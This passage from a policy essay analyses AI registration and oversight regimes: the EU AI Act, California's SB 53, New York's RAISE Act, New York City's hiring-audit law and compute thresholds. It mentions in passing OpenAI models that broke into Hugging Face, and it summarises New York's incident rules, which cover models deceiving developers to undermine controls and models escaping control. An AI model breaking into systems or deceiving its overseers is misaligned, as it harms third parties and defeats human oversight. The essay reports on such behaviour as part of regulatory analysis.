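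The Commission has since taken a firm tone. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. A recall does nothing about a model that is still inside the laboratory and not yet available to customers.

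In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers partly decide for themselves what counts as "frontier" or "safe" and when they have tested enough, and that the Act does not make them disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Without something like it, the AI Office can collect full answers from 30 companies and still struggle to compare them.

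### California publishes and New York registers

US states have filled part of the gap left by the 2023 order. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the New York law in December 2025 while objecting that it was too broad and unspecific. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

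Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning (Davis Polk, 2026). Both also separate ordinary frontier developers from large ones, whose gross revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. This is roughly the foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

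California has no register and relies on what developers publish and on the reports they send to its Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovery. Publication lets outsiders check a company against its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. California would have no record of a developer that published nothing and that nobody suspected of having a frontier model.

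New York requires nearly the same publications and adds a registration duty. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5%, or has in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the state's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

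Section 1428 contains no procedure for the state to reject a statement, so the company meets the condition by filing. The requirement is therefore a registration duty, although it reads like a licence, and the registration expires. As with the old copyright renewals, a company that does nothing after a valid filing will eventually lose its protection, but here it will also be breaking the law.

The statement is mostly about the company. The statute doesn't require it to include the name of any model, the compute used or any test results, though the state's oversight office can require further information. An EU notice, by contrast, concerns a particular model and must include evidence that the model crossed the threshold. New York's office will have a contact at the company, but it will have to learn about the models from what the company publishes and from the quarterly summaries.

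Incident reports will add to that, but only for severe cases. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model that is aimed at undermining the developer's controls, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably have nothing to report under this definition unless the damage passed $1 billion.

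The office must withhold individual reports from freedom of information requests and will publish anonymised totals from 2028. It may share reports with other government bodies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the state could use an existing platform for financial regulators to share them securely with other states.

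### Who has registered in New York?

The state's Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to register, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* describes the deadline. Neither article names a company that has registered. The office must publish a list of registered developers, but that duty takes effect with the rest of the Act, so the public may not learn before January who has registered.

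New York is still hiring the staff who will check compliance. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the oversight office's first full-time hire in September. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations, with a leader chosen and recruitment under way. A small staff may be enough to find missing entries, because so few companies both exceed 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million, but judging whether safety frameworks are good will take more people. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a proposed second law that would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources companies use.

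### One model under four rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, sells it in the EU, California and New York, and has revenue of $400 million. That amount of training is five times the EU's threshold but only half of the American ones. Later the company trains the model further, bringing the total to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue rises to $600 million.

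| Rule | 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $400 million | 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, had it survived | No report on the model | Quarterly reports under the proposed rule |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks, then systemic-risk duties unless the company's arguments succeed | The same duties |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Published framework and release report, quarterly summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
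| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement and a share of costs |

Revenue does not affect the EU classification, but it matters a great deal in the two states, where it takes effect with a delay. Say the company earns $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, and begins the extra training in June 2027. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training and intends to pass 10²⁶ operations, so the company becomes one in June. But the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's $400 million, so the company is not yet a large developer. If it releases the model in October, it only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large developer and needs a disclosure statement on file to keep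 operating the model in New York.

Between June and January the company owes the release report and any incident reports, but the attorney general cannot fine it for failing to deliver them, because the penalties in Section 1427 of the Act apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory that lived on investors' money rather than revenue would be in the same position for years. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

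The company could also stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It would then have no obligations under the American state laws, regardless of its wealth or its model's capability. The EU presumption would still apply, and contesting it would mean giving the Commission evidence about the model. Neither state's definition of a frontier model lets officials include a powerful model that falls below the threshold, or lets a company argue that a model above it should be exempt. The EU's rule takes more work to operate, but it can correct both kinds of mistake.

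Suppose a company takes an openly published model that another developer trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and adapts it using a further 10²⁴. New York and California count the earlier compute towards the model's total, but they define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so the company doesn't qualify. The EU's guidelines reach a similar result by a different test. They treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fifty times what the company used.

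### How well does compute track capability?

Compute thresholds are based on a pattern that OpenAI researchers described in 2020. They trained language models of the same general design with increasing amounts of compute, and increased model size and data to match. The error in predicting the next piece of text fell smoothly, by about a tenth for each tenfold increase in compute. Models with lower prediction error usually have broader abilities, so among models built at the same time with similar methods, those trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable.

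However, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued, a level that took 10²⁵ operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 takes about 9 × 10²³ in December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold. At the slow end of the range it would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and at the fast end about 2 × 10²³. At any of these rates, a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind can now stay well below the threshold.

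In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI estimated that R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, around a third of the EU threshold. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

Part of the explanation is that developers shifted computation from training to use. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps can improve the answer. None of the four rules counts the computation used for these steps. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. The EU's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to produce such outputs, but if the outputs come from someone else's model, the developer's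 total stays low.

The thresholds also become too broad over time. The largest training runs have grown several-fold each year, so companies some way behind the leaders soon cross a threshold that only the leaders reached in 2023. Epoch's count of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations rose from a handful to more than 30 in about two years. A fixed threshold therefore adds paperwork for models that are no longer remarkable, and it still misses some efficient models with dangerous abilities.

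Researchers disagree about the value of compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit laboratory, argued in 2024 that they were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them that year as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but said they should not by themselves decide which safeguards those models need. A company can calculate compute before training starts and is unlikely to underestimate it badly by accident, which are advantages that capability tests lack.

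Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds fits the EU's rule better than the American ones, because the EU threshold opens a procedure in which the developer and the regulator can bring other evidence, while the thresholds in California and New York settle whether a model is covered. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, for instance based on their spending on AI research. New York's register already lists companies, but only those with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

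All three surviving rules provide for revision. The Commission can change the EU threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, assembled experts to work on classification methods, and one of their six reports deals with compute thresholds (JRC 2025). California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and New York's office can do so in annual reports from 2028. In both states, the legislature would have to amend the law for these changes to take effect.

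## Do public registers fill up when companies classify their own systems?

Two engineers who add up the computation in a training run should get roughly the same answer. Most rules for everyday AI products depend on something harder to measure, such as whether a program decides who gets a job interview or only helps a recruiter decide. Usually the company that sells or uses the program makes that judgment. When a company decides for itself whether a rule covers its product, this is called self-classification.

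Regulators have practical reasons to let companies classify their own systems. No agency could examine every piece of office software in advance, and a company knows best how its staff use a program. But self-classification makes a register hard to interpret. If a hundred firms might fall under a rule and four register, each of the other ninety-six may have nothing to declare, may have interpreted the definition in its own favour, or may never have heard of the rule. An outsider cannot tell which, because only the companies have the relevant facts.

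### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it every year, to post a summary of the results on its website and to tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

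The auditor compares selection rates across groups. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has complied.

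The definition of a tool gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software counts. Under the city's rules, a program counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. For example, two employers could buy the same CV-scoring program. The first bases its shortlist 40% on the score, 30% on experience and 30% on a recruiter's reading, so it needs an audit, while the second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so it doesn't. Candidates cannot see these percentages.

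Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, when the law had been in force for about four months, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

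Wright and colleagues declined to call 5% a compliance rate. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use a covered tool. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the audit on a page the students missed. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues called this condition "null compliance", in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Among employers that used covered tools, the share that had posted audits could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used them, to 100%, if only those 14 did.

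When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but a count of published audits would not show this.

The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it offers little evidence about shops or warehouses. In a later, broader search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, but much of that software may not meet the city's definition.

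### Why an employer might keep an audit private

In the filing model for earlier registration duties, the benefit of filing was never less than zero. For an employer with a poor audit it is negative, because other laws forbid discrimination in hiring and a published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant sue. If an employer thinks publishing would add a 5% chance of a $20 million settlement, the expected cost is $1 million. The city's largest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, so not publishing would be cheaper even if the employer were certain to be caught.

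The published audits are consistent with some employers reasoning this way. Nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not reply to the researchers' questions and may have taken the report down because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

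Anyone who judged the city's hiring software by the published results would therefore probably overrate it, as happens with drug trials. Missing data adds to the problem. Gerchick and colleagues showed that many tools with acceptable ratios could fall below 0.8 once the calculation allowed for applicants whose race or sex the employer had not recorded.

The city also does not collect the reports in one place. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues had to save copies as they went, and one publisher removed a report before they had archived it.

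### What the city did about it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied on complaints. Its commissioner told a council committee in June 2025 that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence", had received few complaints and would keep to "an education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

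A low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare. Applicants rejected by a program get the same email as those rejected by a person, and they have no reason to complain unless the employer has disclosed the tool. The department's arrangements for receiving complaints also got in the way. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit of the law's first two years, in which the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors phoned the city's general helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department received only two complaints in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report written with AI assistance.

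The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. This suggests that the scheme worked badly even among companies that had classified themselves as covered and posted something. The reviews did not cover employers that posted nothing.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps may matter more than any change to the paperwork, because an official who watches recruiters at work can see how much weight they give a score.

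The department now has more staff and a tougher leader. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over under Mayor Zohran Mamdani at the start of 2026. In May, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reported an authorised headcount of 561, the highest in the department's history. It listed recent cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchisees and a used-car dealer, but none under the hiring law. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as centred on enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale, which published *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), now advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Employers may well be reclassifying their software in anticipation, but no public penalty for misclassifying it has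 appeared yet.

### Registers of government algorithms

Public bodies' registers filled slowly, and mostly when someone outside the agencies applied pressure. Yet public bodies should be easier to register than companies, because they rarely have competitors to hide information from and a minister can order them to file.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Registration was voluntary, and the register began with about a hundred algorithms. By October 2024 it had several hundred, but most were not AI systems, and some were simple rule-based calculations. That month the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 government organisations, which found 433 AI systems, only 5% of them in the register.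 Ministries had undertaken to register their high-impact algorithms by the end of 2025, and the total passed 1,000 during that year. A register like this can grow while still covering few of the systems that people worry about most.

In November 2021, the UK government published a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, and in February 2024 it announced that central departments would have to use it. Nine months later, the Guardian reported that the public list held nine entries and that no department had added one since the announcement. A batch of new records followed within weeks, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 by January 2025. The timing suggests that bad publicity did more than the mandate alone, though officials may have been preparing those entries anyway. Even 33 was low, since the National Audit Office had found that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed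 were already using AI.

The United States has the largest inventory, under a December 2020 executive order that required federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, with exceptions for classified and some other systems. GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on each. It also found that one of the two cybersecurity uses the Department of Homeland Security had listed was not AI.

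The government's combined public inventory grew from 710 AI uses in 2023 to more than 1,700 in December 2024. Between those counts, the White House budget office issued detailed instructions requiring agencies to say which uses affected people's rights or safety. From December 2024, agencies had to stop any such use that lacked the required safeguards, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Listing a use could now bring new obligations, and a central office was checking the lists. Some of the growth came from agencies using more AI. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, the number of generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282 over the same year.

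New York City has a similar scheme for its own agencies, with a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

Government registers are easier to check than compliance with the hiring law. An auditor with legal access can count the systems in the agencies and compare the total with the register, as the Dutch Court of Audit did. Nobody has made such a count of the software that New York's private employers use.

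### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act addresses the missing denominator by requiring companies to register systems even when they claim an exemption. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. A system for one of these uses is normally "high-risk", and its provider must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Providers must register most of these systems in a publicly searchable EU database before selling them, though systems for policing and migration go into a restricted section.

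Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk after all. As the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, the system must pose no significant risk of harm and must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter;
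- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's certificates.

None of the four applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. Such a system is always high-risk. This closes the gap that the two New York employers illustrate. A program that scores candidates from their CVs would almost certainly count as profiling, so an employer in Paris could not avoid the rules by lowering the score's weight from 40% to 30%.

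A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to national authorities on request. It must also register the system under Article 49(2). In the 2024 text, the entry included the provider's name and contact details, the system's purpose, the condition the provider relied on and a short summary of its grounds.

Honest providers will often find the classification difficult. In 2023, before legislators had settled the exemption, the German appliedAI Institute tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

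Registering exempt systems lets an authority estimate how many exemption claims are wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that providers sell 1,000 systems for Annex III uses, of which 600 are high-risk and 400 qualify for the exemption. Providers wrongly claim the exemption for 150 of the high-risk systems and ignore the law for another 50. If exempt systems stay out of the database, it contains 400 entries, and outsiders cannot tell how many systems are missing or why. If exempt systems are included, it contains another 550 entries, each with a name and a stated reason. An authority could request the documents for a random 55 of those, find about 15 unjustified claims and estimate that roughly 150 of the 550 are wrong.

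Registering exempt systems reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The register still misses the 50 systems whose providers ignore the law. It also misses systems whose makers decide that their products fall outside the Annex III list, since that decision requires no entry.

### The attempt to drop the duty

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the requirement to register exempt systems, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that by definition posed no significant risk. Providers would still have to document their assessments, and authorities could still ask to see them.

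This argument has some merit. The EU had already abolished its general data-processing notices for a similar reason. Makers of document-sorting software may also not want to appear in a database of high-risk AI, where customers could misread the entry and competitors could study it.

The savings, however, were probably small. The Commission expected the whole digital package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total also covers changes to rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity. If each entry takes six hours of an employee's time at €50 an hour, registering 10,000 exempt systems would cost €3 million, or 0.06% of the €5 billion. Six hours is a generous estimate, since the form mostly repeats an assessment the provider has already written. The expensive part is working out and documenting whether the exemption applies, which the Commission proposed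 to keep requiring.

Opponents argued that a power to request documents is of little use to an official who doesn't know that the system exists. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised keeping the duty, because deleting it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they shouldn't. Article 80 of the Act lets national authorities check whether a provider has wrongly classified a system as exempt, and requires them to take the database into account. The Commission needs the same information, because Article 6 obliges it to remove any of the four conditions if reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Without the register, that evidence would have to come from complaints and chance discoveries, which served New York poorly.

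Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the deletion. According to the law firm Cooley, providers that rely on Article 6(3) must still register but may use a simplified procedure. This seems the better choice, since a short entry with a name, a purpose and the condition claimed is enough for an authority to draw a sample. The amended Act took effect on 27 July 2026.

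The same amendment delayed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

The first entries will also cover only some of the systems in use. Cooley notes that if a provider has lawfully sold a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that a company launches in November 2027 and leaves substantially unchanged could therefore be lawfully missing from the database in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

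## Why would a company register at all?

Some systems are missing from a register because the law allows it, and others because their makers knew they had to register and decided not to. Ignorance may explain why many small businesses don't register, but a developer that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can also pay lawyers to read the rules. Its managers can compare the burden of filing with the consequences of not registering.

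### The filing decision

A company that cares only about money files if:

C + E < p × F + L

C is the cost of filing, including staff time and fees. E is the exposure from filing, meaning the losses a company expects because an authority, a competitor or a legal claimant now knows more about it. The chance that the authority notices a missing entry and acts on it is p, and F is the penalty if it does. L is whatever else an unregistered company loses, such as customers who won't buy from it.

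The simpler model for copyright renewals and ownership reports used the benefit of filing in place of L. These are equivalent, because a benefit that only registered companies get is a loss to the others. The model needs a separate term for exposure because some New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private.

Under New York's RAISE Act, a large frontier developer without a current disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is 0.07% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large. At the same rate, a person earning $50,000 a year would pay about $37. The state's oversight office can also collect the company's unpaid share of the state's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

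The other figures in this example are invented, for a company with revenue just above $500 million.

| Term | What it covers | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| C | $20,000 of paperwork and a $300,000 share of the state's costs | $320,000 |
| E | A 10-point rise in the chance of a $1 million penalty for some other breach, once the office has the company on file | $100,000 |
| F | A year of daily fines and the unpaid $300,000 share | $665,000 |
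| L | A 2.5% chance of losing the $10 million a year that the company earns from New York customers | $250,000 |

Filing costs this company $420,000 in all. If L were zero, the company would file only if it put p above 63%, since 63% of $665,000 is about $420,000. With L at $250,000, it would file even if it put p at 26%.

For a well-known developer, p is probably close to 100%. The company then owes its share of the state's costs whether or not it registers, so the choice is between $365,000 in fines and $20,000 of paperwork plus the exposure from filing. A company that expects that exposure to cost more than $345,000, and expects no other loss from not registering, would do better to pay the fine every year.

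A company that files false information faces the same penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrects the filing. Because false information is harder to spot than a missing entry, a company with something to hide risks less from this penalty by filing a false statement than by filing nothing.

### Exposure and market access in New York

Filing creates few new obligations in New York, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and report incidents whether or not it has registered. But filing makes the company easier to check, and the penalties for breaking those other duties are much larger than the daily fine. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident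 or breaks its own framework. The oversight office levies the daily fine itself, while the attorney general has to sue for the larger penalties, according to EconoTimes.

The attorney general might argue that a missing disclosure statement is also a document that the company failed to "transmit". If that argument succeeded, the maximum fines for the first year would rise to $1.365 million. No court has considered it, because the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

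The Act also limits exposure by giving private citizens no right to sue over violations and by keeping incident reports out of public view. However, under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office must consider passing those reports to the attorney general. New York's frontier developers therefore have less reason to hide than its employers with poor bias audits.

The value of L is harder to estimate. The section that bars unregistered developers from operating frontier models in the state provides only for fines and costs. But an older New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law, so a developer that kept refusing to register could in principle lose access to the state's market. It could also lose customers. The department that supervises the state's banks and insurers includes the office that will publish the list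 of registered developers, so a bank that buys AI services would have an obvious reason to check that its supplier is on the list.

It has no duty to look, however. If it did, L could become much larger than any fine.

### Making buyers check

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers register any model slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to pass any test. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model, or for any company, person or government body to use one. Hadfield was an independent policy adviser to OpenAI at the time.

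By 2026 Hadfield had narrowed the proposal so that only commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered. Banks already have to make a similar check before they open an account for a company. Thousands of businesses would then be checking for unregistered models on the state's behalf, and developers would hear from their own customers if a model wasn't registered.

Suppose commercial customers account for $8 million of the $10 million in the New York example, and all of them check. Staying unregistered would then cost the company $8 million a year, about 19 times the cost of filing. The company would register even if officials never looked for missing entries, and even if the customers who checked accounted for only a little over 5% of that $8 million.

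Hadfield also wants registration to work as an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and buyers would have to stop using them. This works quickly only if buyers keep checking that a model is still registered. Hadfield suggests that their software might check at every API call, meaning every time it sends the model a request.

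*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a buyer would do this. The registry would keep its technical details confidential but offer a public search page where each model has its own identifier. It would also issue digital certificates, like those that let a browser confirm a website's identity, and a badge for developers to display. Hadfield co-wrote the report, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it develops the same idea and is not independent support for it.

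McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through buyers and secondarily through fines on developers. They think fixed fines are hard to set because the same sum could ruin a small academic team and be trivial for a large laboratory. They prefer a percentage of annual turnover, as in the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4%. A fine of 1% on a turnover of $500 million would be $5 million, almost 14 times New York's yearly total. With that fine and L at zero, the company in the example would file if it put p above about 8%. But a percentage fine would do little to deter a laboratory that is funded by investors and has almost no turnover.

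The 2023 article also claims that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve a closer look. A missing entry would be much more informative than a filed one, because a developer of this size can hardly have overlooked the duty, while a developer with bad intentions could easily register.

### Cloud providers as checkers

A buyer can check a model only once somebody offers it for sale, but companies that rent out computing power could notice a large training run months earlier. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out servers and processors over the internet. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on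 IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The rule would also have let the commerce secretary restrict customers from particular countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited "know your customer" rules in other industries as the precedent.

Such reports would raise p in the filing formula, because officials could compare them with the register. They would not cover everyone, since the proposal concerned foreign customers and a developer that trains on its own machines has no provider to report it.

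Gatekeeping rules also tend to cover more businesses than their purpose requires. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the draft definition covered content delivery networks, proxy services and services that translate web names into numerical addresses, none of which is used to train models. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

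A stricter rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The government had treated cloud computing as outside its export controls since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close that route.

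Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that level. Running nonstop at full speed, they would need five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore affects customers far too small for New York's register.

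The 2024 proposal would mainly have required providers to ask questions and file reports. The new rule requires permission, so a provider cannot proceed if the government does not respond. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue serving them.

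The duty depends on what the exporter knows, which could give exporters a reason not to ask. To prevent this, American export law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A law on buyer verification would need a similar clause, or a business could escape the duty by never asking which model its software used.

### Models that buyers' checks would miss

A developer that uses a model only inside its own laboratory has no buyer to lose, so L is close to zero and the off-switch has no effect. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, so a model that stayed in the laboratory would never be registered. For example, no customer could have checked the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

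New York's law is better suited to this problem because its registration duty applies to developing a frontier model as well as selling one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* also requires quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, whether or not the model has any buyers. But a company that skips these steps risks only a fine, which may be small compared with what it expects to gain from keeping the work secret.

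Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a different problem because the developer may give the model away and earn nothing from the businesses that would have to check its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should verify the registration of a model it downloads for its own use. She thought in 2025 that the question was not yet pressing because open models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. Measured by training compute, this was already doubtful. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released for download in July 2024, while Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

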